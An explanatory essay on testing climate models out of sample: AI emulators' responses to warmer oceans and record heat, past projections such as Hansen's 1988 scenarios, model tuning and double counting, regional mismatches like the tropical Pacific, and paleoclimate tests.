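| NeuralGCM (two versions) | Fluid equations plus a network | Close to ERA5 | Warms more than the ocean |
| DLESyM | Learned steps | Close globally, too weak over land | Warms more than the ocean |
| ArchesWeather (two versions) | Learned steps | Close globally, with abrupt jumps over land | Warms, but no more than the ocean |
| ACE2.1 | Learned steps | Too weak | Cools |
| cBottle | Separate snapshots for given ocean temperatures | Close until 2014, then too weak | Cools |
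| MD-1.5 | Learned monthly steps | Too weak | Cools |

Three of the eight models cooled the continents when the oceans warmed. Part of the reason may be how the groups filled in sea surface temperatures over land, where there are none. For cBottle and MD-1.5, they used a constant that stayed the same when the ocean warmed. For DLESyM, they interpolated from the surrounding ocean, so the inputs over land also rose by 2 or 4°C, which made its test easier. The filled values can't be the whole explanation, because ArchesWeather also used a constant and still warmed the land, while ACE2.1 needed no filled values and cooled it.

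Good performance on the historical climate gave little indication of these failures. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) found that five of the AI models agreed with one another on monthly land temperatures much better than five physics-based models did, probably because the AI models had all learned the same seasonal cycle from ERA5. Their range of temperatures also matched ERA5's better, although their extremes were too mild. With the ocean 2°C warmer, the variance between the AI models roughly doubled, from 0.73 to 1.42 degrees squared. That comparison left out cBottle and MD-1.5, two of the three models that had cooled the land.

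### Record-breaking weather

An ocean 4°C warmer everywhere lies far outside the training data. Record-breaking weather lies only slightly outside it, and researchers can check forecasts of such weather against what happened.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) collected every case in 2020 in which the weather at a grid point broke its 1979–2017 record for that month. It found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Across all weather, GraphCast and Fuxi (another AI model) forecast temperature better than HRES, the European Centre's high-resolution physics-based model, at most lead times. For the record-breaking cases, HRES had smaller errors at nearly every lead time. The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts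 had a soft upper limit.

Zhang and colleagues read this as a failure of extrapolation, but it could instead result from how the networks were trained. Suppose tomorrow's temperature has a 30 per cent chance of being 41°C and a 70 per cent chance of being 37°C, and the existing record is 40°C. The average, 38.2°C, is the forecast with the smallest expected squared error. A network trained to minimise squared error will therefore forecast about 38.2°C and miss the new record whenever it happens, even if the network has learned the odds correctly.

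Scoring only the days when a record was broken also rewards a model that forecasts too many records. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore also counted false alarms in forecasts for 2022. HRES missed 47 per cent of heat records, and 65 per cent of the heat records it forecast did not happen. Aurora, an AI model, missed 73 per cent, but only 29 per cent of the records it forecast were false alarms. HRES generally came first on a score that ignores false alarms, while the AI models generally did better on one that penalises them heavily. After separating information from calibration, the team found similar amounts of information about extremes in all the models' forecasts.

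Forecasts that give probabilities avoid the averaging problem. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, also for 2022. Depending on lead time, 39 to 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than every run in the Centre's ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext2, an AI ensemble from Google. A simple statistical correction cut the Centre's figure to between 9 and 16 per cent, so the gap arose mostly because the Centre's ensemble was too narrow and too cool. But on the Brier score for records three days ahead, WeatherNext2 improved on the uncorrected ensemble by 24 per cent, while the statistical correction improved on it by only 14 per cent.

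On the best current evidence, therefore, AI models can forecast record heat at least as well as physics-based ones. That evidence covers only one variable in one year, and the ranking partly depends on which analysis the forecasts are scored against, although the AI models also did better when scored against weather station measurements. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation.

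Performance on record-breaking weather is also weak evidence of how a model would perform in a different climate. A temperature that breaks the record in one place may be ordinary a few hundred kilometres away, or a month later, so the training data often contain similar weather. Zhang and colleagues mention the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024, which GraphCast forecast well, possibly because it resembled past extremes in other regions. But the data contain no example of a planet whose oceans are all 4°C warmer.

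### Correct trends for the wrong reasons

Even a model that reproduces past warming may do so in a way that would fail in the future. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends* (Rucker, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) compared trends for 1981–2014 from 37 runs each of ACE2 and NeuralGCM with those of physics-based models. Unlike the AIMIP version, this version of ACE2 had carbon dioxide as an input.

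Both AI models captured the extra warming of the Arctic, which was easier because the researchers had given them the sea ice and ocean temperatures. More surprisingly, both came closer than the physics-based models to the observed warming high above the tropics, which such models have long exaggerated. ACE2 also best matched how warming varies with height in the northern middle latitudes, although it contains no fluid equations. Both models underestimated the rise in extreme heat in the southwestern United States and failed to reproduce the drying there.

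Most of those years were in the training data, so the comparison could not show whether the models had learned the right causes. Baxter and colleagues tested this by rerunning the same version of ACE2 with carbon dioxide fixed at its average over the training years. The ocean still warmed as observed, but the land no longer did. In physics-based models, fixing carbon dioxide and the other external drivers reduced land warming by only about a third, from 0.90 to 0.60°C, because most of the warming reaches the land from the ocean. In ACE2, nearly all of the land warming depended on carbon dioxide.

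Other models reproduced effects whose causes were missing from their inputs. Rising carbon dioxide and ozone loss have cooled the stratosphere, and most of the AIMIP models reproduced this cooling without having either as an input. cBottle reproduced the regular reversals of the winds high above the equator with a correlation of 0.98 up to 2014, but the correlation was −0.1 from 2015 to 2024. It generates each snapshot separately and cannot carry a cycle forward in time, so it had apparently memorised which winds accompanied which pattern of ocean temperatures.

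### Why the historical record is not enough

These errors are hard to avoid when a model learns only from the past, because ocean temperatures and carbon dioxide rose together. Suppose land warming depends on ocean warming S and on the forcing from carbon dioxide C:

land warming = a × S + b × C

Suppose also that over the training period the ocean warmed by 0.4°C, the forcing rose by 0.8 watts per square metre, and the land warmed by 1.0°C. Many pairs of a and b fit equally well:

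| Explanation of past warming | a | b | Land warming in the record | Land warming if the ocean warms 2°C and carbon dioxide stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the ocean | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0°C | 3.0°C |
| Only carbon dioxide | 0 | 1.25 | 1.0°C | 0°C |
| Only the ocean | 2.5 | 0 | 1.0°C | 5.0°C |

More years of data do not help to choose between these explanations as long as S and C rise in proportion. The second row resembles ACE2. We would expect the third if carbon dioxide were not an input, because the model could only attribute carbon dioxide's effects to the ocean. El Niño changes ocean temperatures without much change in carbon dioxide, but it warms one region for about a year, so it provides little evidence about the effect of warming every ocean permanently.

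This cannot be the whole explanation, because a model that attributes all warming to the ocean should warm the land too much when the ocean warms, and three AIMIP models cooled it. Another likely cause is that training on short forecasts barely penalises a wrong response to slow changes. Suppose the land has warmed by 1°C since the start of the record, and a network wrongly pulls temperatures back towards the old average with a time constant of 10 days. Over one six-hour step, this adds an error of only about 0.025°C. If the ordinary forecast error is 0.5°C, the mean squared error rises from 0.2500 to 0.2506, or about 0.25 per cent. Over a month-long run, however, the network would lose 95 per cent of the warming.

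After each pass through the training data, ACE2's developers ran eight five-year simulations and compared the results with the network's short-range error. The version with the lowest short-range error did not necessarily simulate the climate most accurately. Developers can use long simulations to choose between versions, but this mainly helps with the climate they already have data for.

### Keeping some of the equations

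Hybrid models use physical equations for well-understood processes and networks for the rest. NeuralGCM, from Google Research, solves the equations of large-scale fluid motion and uses a network for processes too small for its grid, such as convection. In AIMIP, all its runs closely followed the observed warming over land, and the land warmed more than the ocean in the +2°C and +4°C tests. Baxter and colleagues judged its response to ocean temperatures the most consistent with physics-based models. This is likely because its equations calculate how heat moves from the ocean to the land, however warm the ocean is.

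The evidence for hybrids is still limited. NeuralGCM was the only hybrid in AIMIP, and DLESyM passed the same test without fluid equations, though its inputs helped. In the 2025 comparison, NeuralGCM also exaggerated near-surface warming in the tropics, where ACE2 did better. The tested versions did not take greenhouse gases as inputs, so they could not show what carbon dioxide does when the ocean stays the same.

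CliMA, another hybrid, calculates the effect of greenhouse gases on radiation explicitly and conserves mass and energy. Its developers use learned formulas where present-day data probably cover future conditions, as with snow. The range of snow conditions across today's latitudes and altitudes plausibly includes those of a warmer world, so a network trained on current snow would mostly be interpolating. Clouds are harder because warming and carbon dioxide affect them separately, and the historical record mixes the two effects.

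### Two minimum requirements

Beucler and colleagues, several of whom helped to build ACE2, NeuralGCM or CliMA, propose two minimum requirements for using AI in climate modelling:

1. Forcings such as greenhouse gases and aerosols must enter the model explicitly enough that users can change each one separately.
2. Developers must test the model under conditions outside its training range, including extremes and combinations of forcings that never occurred.

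The AIMIP models do not meet the first requirement for carbon dioxide. To keep them from inferring the date from it, the rules excluded it as an input, so no one can change it. Adding it as an input is not enough. The version of ACE2 that Baxter and colleagues tested had carbon dioxide as an input but attributed far too much of past warming to it. A model must also learn the separate effect of each forcing from data or take it from physical equations.

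Physics-based simulations can supply training data for other climates. ACE2-SOM, a version of ACE2 coupled to a simple physics-based ocean, was trained on simulated climates that had fully adjusted to present-day, doubled and quadrupled carbon dioxide. It correctly reproduced the climate for tripled carbon dioxide, which lay between its training cases. But in its training data, high carbon dioxide always came with a warm ocean. When researchers suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide, the model's atmosphere reached its fully warmed state within about 90 days, long before the ocean could have warmed, and violated conservation of energy.

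Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, addressed this by adding training simulations in which carbon dioxide and ocean temperature varied independently. Beucler and colleagues report that the new version separated the two effects better, including in the sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide and other cases held out of training. It roughly matched two earlier versions on the tests each had handled best, with about 25 per cent fewer training samples than either. Aerosols and other greenhouse gases would also need to vary independently in the training simulations.

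The correct answers in these tests came from SHiELD, the physics-based model that had also produced the training data. Beucler and colleagues warn that such tests show whether a network matches the reference model, not whether it matches the Earth. A network trained on the Met Office's HadGEM3-GC3.1 and another trained on its less sensitive predecessor could each pass every test against its own reference, yet their estimates of the warming from doubled carbon dioxide would differ by 2.3°C. Failures are easier to interpret, because land that cools when every ocean warms would be implausible whichever physics-based model supplied the answers.

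## How well have climate models done on the warming already seen?

The people who build physics-based models know how much the world has warmed and can adjust a model until it matches. A hindcast of the warming since 1970 is therefore weaker evidence than a projection published in 1970, when nobody could fit a model to temperatures that had yet to occur. Old projections are strict out-of-sample tests, but they are scarce because greenhouse warming takes decades to stand out from natural variability.

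### Projections published in advance

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues searched the literature for papers that gave both future global temperatures and the carbon dioxide concentrations behind them. Eleven papers from 1970 to 1993 supplied 14 projections, and the IPCC's first three assessments, the last from 2001, supplied one each. The oldest projections came from simple energy-budget calculations. The first from a model that simulates the circulation of the atmosphere dates from 1988.

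The team compared each projected trend with the observed one, from the year of publication to 2017 or the end of the projection. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the two trends included zero. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent. Of the rest, four showed more warming than was observed and three showed less.

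They also gave each projection a skill score, using a forecast of no change as the baseline. For a single trend, the score works out at roughly:

skill = 1 − |projected trend − observed trend| / |observed trend|

The average score was 0.69, so a typical projection missed the observed trend by about 31 per cent. The scores compare each projection with a forecast of no change, which is a weak baseline because any projection that warms at less than twice the observed rate beats it. The baseline is even weaker for later projections. In 1970 scientists thought the world had been cooling for a few decades, so a forecast of no change was reasonable, but by 2001 anyone could extend the warming trend of the previous thirty years. The IPCC's 2001 projection, which scored 0.81, is therefore much less impressive than a calculation that the British meteorologist J. S. Sawyer published in 1972, which scored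 0.83.

The 17 projections are not independent tests, because they cover overlapping periods of the same warming, and most of the early ones used climate sensitivity values from a few older models.

### Separating physics from emissions

A temperature projection can fail because the physics is wrong or because people emitted more or less than the modellers assumed. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues compared warming per unit of forcing. The method follows from the energy-budget formula, N = F − λT. While the forcing rises steadily, the heat entering the oceans grows roughly in proportion to the warming, so N = κT, where κ is the ocean's heat uptake per degree. Substituting this gives:

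T = F / (λ + κ)

The same relation holds at the moment carbon dioxide has doubled, when F equals F₂ₓ, the forcing from a doubling, and T is by definition the transient climate response. Using the observed changes ΔT and ΔF to eliminate λ + κ gives:

implied TCR = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF

The team set F₂ₓ, the forcing from a doubling of CO₂, at 3.7 watts per square metre. If the world warms by 0.18°C per decade while forcing rises by 0.4 watts per square metre per decade, the implied transient climate response (TCR) is 3.7 × 0.18 / 0.4, or about 1.7°C. A model that projected 0.27°C per decade, 50% more warming, would have the same implied TCR if its makers had assumed that forcing would rise by 0.6 per decade. In that case, the model projected too much warming only because its makers overestimated emissions.

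By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Five that had failed on temperature alone passed, and one that had passed failed. The average skill score stayed at 0.69 because the correction helped some projections and hurt others. The correction also widened the error bars, because estimates of aerosol forcing are imprecise. For Syukuro Manabe's 1970 projection, the skill score ranged from 0.57 to 0.99 on temperature but from −0.11 to 0.94 on implied TCR, and a projection with such a wide range can pass without being accurate. The count of 14 is therefore good evidence that the models did not systematically exaggerate or understate the response to forcing, but weaker evidence that any one of them had the response right.

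### Hansen's three scenarios

James Hansen and colleagues at NASA published the best-known of these projections in 1988, the year Hansen testified to the United States Congress about global warming. They ran one model with three assumptions about emissions. Scenario A was a deliberately high extreme, Scenario B was the one they considered most plausible, and Scenario C assumed drastic cuts. The last column of the table comes from RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, a page that working climate scientists updated in January 2026. The observed trend on the same basis is 0.23°C per decade.

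| Scenario | Growth of forcing, compared with observations to 2017 | Skill on temperature | Skill on implied TCR | Warming per decade since 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% faster | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.35°C |
| B | 27% faster | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.29°C |
| C | Roughly constant forcing after 2000 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.15°C |

Up to 2017, Scenario B warmed about 54 per cent faster than the real world. Its forcing also grew about 27 per cent too fast, mainly because the scenario assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons (industrial gases that include the refrigerants banned to protect the ozone layer). The forcing error explains only a little over half of the excess warming, which critics treated as a failure of the model. Per unit of forcing, the model produced about 21 per cent more warming than observed (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the uncertainty.

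The correction doesn't work for Scenario C, where forcing stops rising but temperatures continue to climb because the oceans are still warming in response to earlier forcing. ΔT grows while ΔF doesn't, so the formula gives an inflated TCR. The model therefore passes in Scenarios A and B but fails in C, although its physics is identical in all three.

### Right temperature, wrong physics

J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection had a skill score of 0.91 on temperature, the second highest of the 17, but only 0.41 on implied TCR. It was the only one that passed on temperature but failed once the team allowed for forcing. Several calculations from the 1970s made the response too large by assuming that the atmosphere adjusts to a forcing at once, which ignores the heat going into the oceans. They also made the total forcing too small by counting only carbon dioxide.

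The size of the first error can be estimated from the earlier example of a transient response, in which λ was 1.3 and the oceans absorbed 1.4 watts per square metre after 2.0°C of warming, so κ was 0.7. Without κ, the warming per unit of forcing is 1/1.3 instead of 1/2.0, which is 54 per cent too large. A forcing 35 per cent too small would cancel this error completely. Such a model would have produced accurate temperatures for decades, but would still have overestimated the warming at the moment carbon dioxide doubled by 54 per cent.

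Gavin Schmidt, one of Hausfather's co-authors, also describes the opposite case in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019). S. Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider projected far too little warming in 1971, mainly because their calculation omitted the adjustment of the stratosphere and the sunlight that water vapour absorbs. Schneider identified the problem in 1975, and his new calculation with Starley Thompson in 1981 was much more accurate. Scientists found and corrected the error by reasoning from the physics, well before the temperature record could have exposed it.

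Gavin Schmidt concludes that success across such different kinds of model should increase confidence that current models are right for mostly the right reasons. This is fair for global temperature. But Sawyer's calculation had no winds, ocean currents or simulated clouds, and it did about as well as any projection since, though Schmidt calls its accuracy somewhat fortuitous. Since such a simple calculation can pass this test, a modern model's success on it is little evidence that the parts Sawyer left out are right.

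### The record up to 2026

Zeke Hausfather's *Comparing climate models with observations* (Skeptical Science, December 2025) extends the comparison to the last three rounds of CMIP. Each round used observed greenhouse gases and other forcings up to a certain year, then a middle-of-the-road scenario. The last row covers only CMIP6 models with a TCR between 1.4 and 2.2°C, the range the IPCC considers likely.

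| Models | Run in about | Observed forcings until | Warming since 1970 | Recent warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP3 | 2004 | 2000 | About right | Too slow |
| CMIP5 | 2011 | 2005 | About 10% too fast | Too slow |
| CMIP6 | 2020 | 2014 | About 23% too fast | About right |
| CMIP6, screened by TCR | 2020 | 2014 | About right | Somewhat slow, but within the models' range |

Most of the period since 1970 is hindcast, even for CMIP3, which did less well on the years it actually projected. For trends that start between 2002 and 2004 and run to 2025, the observed warming is above the range covering the middle 90 per cent of CMIP3 models. The observed trend over the past 18 years is also above the CMIP5 range. So the models that best match the long record have recently been too cool, while the full CMIP6 set matches the recent years but has warmed too much since 1970.

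Hausfather thinks it is too early to say which comparison matters more. The world warmed at about 0.4°C per decade from 2011 to 2025, but 2011 was a strong La Niña year, the cool counterpart of El Niño, and 2024 was an El Niño year. He puts the human-caused part closer to 0.3°C per decade. Another reason for caution is that much of an earlier gap disappeared. From 1998 to 2012 the world seemed to warm more slowly than models projected, but the gap shrank after scientists corrected for a change from ship to buoy measurements and a few warmer years passed. The present gap between observations and CMIP5 is larger and in the other direction. RealClimate's *2025 Updates* (2026), which includes 2025 data, describes the basic story as similar to the year before.

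The screened models' good match with observed warming should also count for less as evidence, because the IPCC's likely range for TCR already reflects that warming. Models selected by that range can be expected to match the observations fairly well.

Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues projected in *Global Temperature in 2025, 2026, 2027* (2025) that 2027 would set a record of 1.7°C above the 1880–1920 average. By June 2026, in *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year*, they expected a record that year already. They based this on a high climate sensitivity, which implies that cooling by aerosols was still increasing between 1970 and 2005 and hid part of the greenhouse warming. Hausfather replied in Skeptical Science's *Why Hansen may end up being right about 2026* that his own forecast gave about a 65 per cent chance of a record in NASA's data. A record would therefore be weak evidence for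 Hansen's account over Hausfather's. Even if Hansen's account made a record certain, seeing one would raise the odds in its favour by a factor of only 1/0.65, or about 1.5.

### How a model comes to match the past

Hansen's argument depends on the trade-off in the earlier example, where two models both matched past warming, one with weak feedbacks and weak aerosol cooling and the other with strong feedbacks and strong aerosol cooling. Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, found this trade-off across a wide range of models. Models with higher sensitivity tended to have smaller total forcing from human activity. That forcing varied by a factor of two across the models, largely because their aerosol forcing varied by a factor of three.

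Knutti (2008), in *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?*, found a correlation of about −0.5 between sensitivity and forcing in CMIP3 as well, and judged it unlikely to be an accident. To test its effect, Knutti ran a simpler climate model many times with different combinations of sensitivity and aerosol cooling. Choosing combinations with a correlation of −0.5 narrowed the spread of simulated temperatures by about 20 per cent. A correlation of −0.8 cut the spread for the twentieth century by more than half, but had little effect by 2100, because greenhouse gases then dominate and aerosols can no longer compensate. Close agreement among models on past warming can therefore make them seem to agree more about future warming than they do.

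Some of the agreement may also have depended on omissions, since only 7 of the 23 CMIP3 models included the brightening of clouds by aerosols. Knutti calculated that with an extra 0.5 watts per square metre of aerosol cooling, the models would match twentieth-century warming only if their average climate sensitivity rose from 3.2 to about 5.2°C. Knutti favoured the explanation that the total aerosol effect is fairly small, but a large effect combined with a high sensitivity remained possible.

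Modellers rarely describe how they arrived at such combinations. *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model to Improve the Match* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) is an exception. It describes how a team at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg openly tuned a model to match past warming. In 2013 the team corrected several programming errors in its atmospheric model and soon found that the equilibrium climate sensitivity had doubled to about 7°C. Low clouds over tropical oceans now thinned out rapidly as the water warmed. The previous version, with a sensitivity of 3.5°C, had already warmed more than the real world did in the twentieth century.

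The team didn't want to restore the errors, and had no plans at the time to add aerosol effects that could have offset the warming. They decided to reduce the sensitivity to about 3°C. Measuring the sensitivity of a full model takes weeks or months of computing, so they used a shortcut. They ran the atmosphere alone for ten years with observed ocean temperatures, ran it again with the ocean 4°C warmer everywhere, and compared the heat lost to space. This gave an estimate of λ overnight, and from it:

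new ECS ≈ old ECS × (old λ / new λ)

In the corrected model λ was about half its old value, so the team estimated a sensitivity of 2 × 3.5, or 7°C. The most effective remedy was to make shallow clouds mix faster with the surrounding air, which lowered the sensitivity without harming the rest of the simulation. Other adjustments did harm it. Letting more of the cloud water freeze, for example, reduced the sensitivity but made the Arctic sea ice too thin. After many trials, one of which gave 4.8°C, they settled on a version with a sensitivity of 2.8°C. Averaged over 100 runs, it follows the observed warming very closely.

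It is hard to know how common this tuning is. In a survey of 23 modelling centres that Mauritsen and Roeckner cite, 35 per cent called twentieth-century warming an important target during development, and 30 per cent did not consider it at all. Choosing which processes to include can also tune a model, even if nobody adjusts a parameter. For a long time, the Hamburg group left the effects of aerosols on clouds out of its models, partly because the simulated warming looked reasonable without them.

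The trade-off has limits because aerosols and greenhouse gases increased at different times. Mauritsen and Roeckner used a simple two-layer climate model to estimate that, with unchanged aerosols, the 7°C version would have warmed about 0.5°C too much. Raising the aerosol cooling from 0.65 to 1.5 watts per square metre corrected the total warming but made the period from the 1960s to the early 2000s too cold. Aerosol cooling in their calculation grew until the 1970s and then changed little, while the greenhouse forcing continued to rise. The timing of the warming can therefore count as evidence against high sensitivity even when the total matches, but only if that aerosol history is right, which Hansen and colleagues dispute. A strong pattern effect, the dependence of feedbacks on where the surface warms, could also reconcile a sensitive model with the record.

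### Can the data used for tuning also support the model?

Many climate scientists would say that the Hamburg model's match with twentieth-century warming is no reason to trust it more. David Randall and Richard Wood wrote in 2007 that a model's agreement with an observation used to tune it "cannot be used to build confidence in that model" (quoted in Steele and Werndl, *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, 2013). On this view, using the same observation to tune a model and to confirm it is double counting and amounts to circular reasoning.

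The philosopher John Worrall has stated the rule most carefully. Data used to set a theory's adjustable constants support those values over others, but they don't support the theory in general. For instance, astronomers who followed Ptolemy could choose the sizes and speeds of his circles to reproduce the backward loops that planets make in the sky. In Copernicus's system, the loops follow from the basic arrangement of the orbits, without any adjustment. Most people feel that the loops support Copernicus much more than Ptolemy.

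Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl, who are also philosophers, reply that the rule does not follow from the standard Bayesian account of evidence. On that account, evidence favours one hypothesis over another to the extent that it was more probable under it:

new odds of A against B = old odds × P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B)

Tuning is an example of this, because it compares versions of one model by how probable each makes the data. It is disputed whether support for the tuned version extends to the model as a whole, but the formula allows that too. The probability of the evidence under a model with adjustable settings is an average over all the settings, weighted by how plausible each setting was beforehand.

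Suppose models A and B each have ten possible settings, all equally plausible at the outset. Six of A's settings reproduce the observed warming, but only one of B's does. After tuning, both models' hindcasts match the record equally well. Yet the observed warming had a probability of 0.6 under A and 0.1 under B, so a person who initially thought the two models equally likely to be correct should now give A a probability of 6/7, or 86 per cent, even though the same data were used to tune both. If six settings of each model had matched, the odds would not have changed.

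In *Model-Selection Theory*, Steele and Werndl (2016) illustrate the point with a study of rising humidity near the Earth's surface between 1973 and 2003. Katharine Willett and colleagues took a climate model's patterns of response to human and natural influences and adjusted the strength of each pattern to fit the data. When they used natural influences alone, no strength gave a satisfactory fit. They used the same humidity data to set the strengths and to show that natural causes were not enough to explain the rise, and this does not seem circular.

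Worrall's rule does hold in some special cases. If two formulas each have three adjustable constants, either can usually be made to match three exact measurements, so a fourth is needed to choose between them. Likewise, a model flexible enough to fit any outcome gains no support from fitting the one observed.

Steele and Werndl are right about the logic, but their calculation requires knowing which settings were plausible beforehand and how many of them would have failed. Climate scientists seldom have this information, because modelling centres can run few trials and publish fewer. That makes the Hamburg team's records valuable. They show that plausible versions of one atmospheric model had sensitivities from 2.8 to 7°C, so the good fit of the final version is some evidence for its settings but very little for the model's general design. Scientists also knew about the warming before they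 judged which settings were plausible, and Steele and Werndl accept that evidence already built into those judgements cannot be counted again. Comparing A with B also gives no information about models that nobody has built.

Cross-validation is one practical compromise. Researchers tune a model to part of the data, score it on the rest, and repeat with a different part left out. *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science*, by Steele and Werndl, discusses it as a method that keeps part of the intuition against double counting. It works best with many separate cases, and a single upward trend offers few, since a modeller who has fitted the 1980s and the 2000s has nearly fitted the 1990s as well. Projections like Sawyer's avoid double counting entirely, because no choice made in 1972 could have depended on the temperature of 1995.

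### Beyond the global average

Global temperature is also easier to reproduce than rainfall, winds or the warming of a particular ocean. Simpson and colleagues compared hindcasts with observed trends in 27 features of the climate. They counted a trend as a success if most models reproduced both its direction and its size, and as a partial success if most models reproduced only its direction.

| Verdict | Number | Examples |
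|---|---|---|
| Success | 10 | Global temperature; total water vapour in the air; marine heatwaves; weaker summer jet stream in the Northern Hemisphere |
| Partial success | 7 | Growing contrast between wet and dry parts of the tropics; shrinking Arctic sea ice; warming high above the tropics |
| Discrepancy | 6 | Pattern of warming in the tropical Pacific; stronger winter jet over the North Atlantic; extra summer heat in western and central Europe |
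| Uncertain | 4 | Winter temperatures in central Eurasia; storms in the Southern Hemisphere |

Climate models have generally done better on heat and moisture than on winds, currents and the regional weather that depends on them, with exceptions both ways. They correctly showed the southern jet stream shifting towards the pole as the ozone layer thinned, and the shift pausing as the layer began to recover. But they show the air near the ground in dry regions becoming more humid, which hasn't happened.

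A mismatch does not necessarily mean that the model is wrong. Simpson and colleagues list five possible causes:

1. The model responds incorrectly to greenhouse gases or other forcings.
2. Its natural variability is wrong. If it is too small, the real trend can fall outside the range of the runs even when the response to forcing is correct.
3. Modellers supplied the wrong forcings. CMIP5 models missed a weakening of summer storms in the Northern Hemisphere that CMIP6 models reproduce, possibly because the later round used different estimates of aerosols.
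4. The observations are wrong. Early satellite and balloon data showed little warming of the lower atmosphere, and improved data later showed much more.
5. The comparison is unfair. Some researchers reported that extreme winter cold was increasing in the north, contrary to the models, until others allowed for changes in which places had measurements.

The list of discrepancies is probably also somewhat too long. Researchers can publish a failure more easily than a success, and if they test 100 trends against a 95 per cent range, about five will fall outside it by chance.

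Agreement with observations can also mislead. Among CMIP5 runs, only those with too much global warming lost Arctic sea ice as fast as observed. A modeller who judged the runs by sea ice alone would therefore have chosen ones that warmed too much.

### The tropical Pacific

The most serious mismatch is in the tropical Pacific, where the water is normally warmer in the west than in the east. This contrast has grown over recent decades, and part of the eastern Pacific has cooled slightly. In most models, greenhouse gases warm the east more than the west over the same period, which reduces the contrast. Simpson and colleagues examined 495 model runs covering 1979 to 2023, and only one had a trend as large as the average observational estimate. Measurements of the ocean are uncertain, but only 20 runs had a trend as large as even the lowest estimate.

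Natural variability could still explain this if the real climate followed a very unusual course or if the models underestimate how much the Pacific varies over decades. But the observed trends are so far out in the range that it is reasonable to suspect an error in the models' response. The Southern Ocean gives another reason to suspect one. Models show it warming since 1979, but it cooled slightly, and experiments that artificially cool it also cool the Pacific at lower latitudes.

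Runs that warm the eastern Pacific more also warm the whole globe more, so this mismatch probably contributes to the excess global warming in some models. But the real world has warmed more than that relation predicts from the small warming of the eastern Pacific. If modellers corrected the Pacific and changed nothing else, many models might then show too little global warming. Some of the agreement on global temperature, the models' best result, may come from errors that cancel, as it did for Mitchell in 1970.

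In "The other climate crisis", published in *Nature* in 2025, Tiffany Shaw and Bjorn Stevens describe a standard approach that has guided climate science for about 60 years. It combines the laws of physics with the assumption that large-scale conditions determine the average effect of small-scale processes, which is what makes parameterization possible. According to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Regional climate signals pose new challenges for climate science*, they think the regional failures may be exposing gaps in that assumption. In the tropics, small and medium-sized disturbances can grow into large changes in the circulation, and current models lack the mechanisms by which this happens. If Shaw and Stevens are right, the models have a structural error. They don't extend this doubt to global warming itself, which models predicted successfully and which follows from basic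 physics. They also accept that the standard approach may still explain many of the surprises.

Models with finer grids offer a way to test the idea. CMIP (2026) reports from a 2026 conference session that a version of an American climate model with grid boxes of roughly 10 km in the ocean and 25 km in the atmosphere reproduced sea-level trends considerably better, including in the tropical Pacific. Other speakers described similar improvements in sea surface temperature. Robb Jnglin Wills presented a possible reason. Many models produce a false second band of tropical rain south of the equator in the eastern Pacific, which seems to stop cooling at higher latitudes from spreading towards the equator through changes in wind and evaporation. Finer models tend to have less of this false rain.

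Researchers have so far tried such fine grids in only a few models. They will need many more runs to establish whether these models make the observed Pacific trend likely, or only less unlikely than before.

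## What do ancient climates test that the instrumental record cannot?

Thermometers have recorded less than 1.5°C of long-term warming since the nineteenth century, and models with very different sensitivities can match it. The geological record contains much larger changes, from about 6°C colder than before industrialisation at the coldest point of the last ice age to roughly 14°C warmer around 50 million years ago. *Past climates inform our future* (Tierney, Poulsen and colleagues, 2020) points out that only this record contains observations of a climate much warmer than today's. Modellers tune to recent observations, so a very different climate can be a true out-of-sample test. Ancient climates are still imperfect analogues for 2100, because the continents were in different places and the oceans had had time to adjust.

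### How a past climate becomes a test

Researchers first reconstruct conditions that differed from today's, such as greenhouse gas levels, ice sheets and coastlines. They enter these conditions into a climate model and run it for hundreds of simulated years, until its temperature has almost stopped changing. Then they compare the result with temperatures inferred from proxies, which are measurable traces that depend on temperature.

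Foraminifera are single-celled sea creatures whose shells contain more magnesium relative to calcium when they grow in warmer water. The shells build up in layers on the sea floor, so a sediment core records past ocean temperatures. On land, researchers use pollen and the shapes of fossil leaves. They can measure carbon dioxide from the last ice age in air trapped in polar ice, but for older periods they need indirect evidence, such as boron isotopes in shells or the density of pores on fossil leaves.

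Three periods receive the most attention. Carbon dioxide was at about 280 parts per million before industrialisation and is now above 420.

| Period | When | Carbon dioxide (parts per million) | Global temperature compared with preindustrial | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last Glacial Maximum | 21,000 years ago | 180–190 | About 6°C colder | Much larger northern ice sheets; sea level about 120 m lower |
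| Mid-Pliocene | 3.2 million years ago | About 400 | About 4°C warmer | Smaller ice sheets on Greenland and Antarctica |
| Early Eocene | 53–49 million years ago | About 1,500 | About 14°C warmer | No ice sheets; different positions of the continents |

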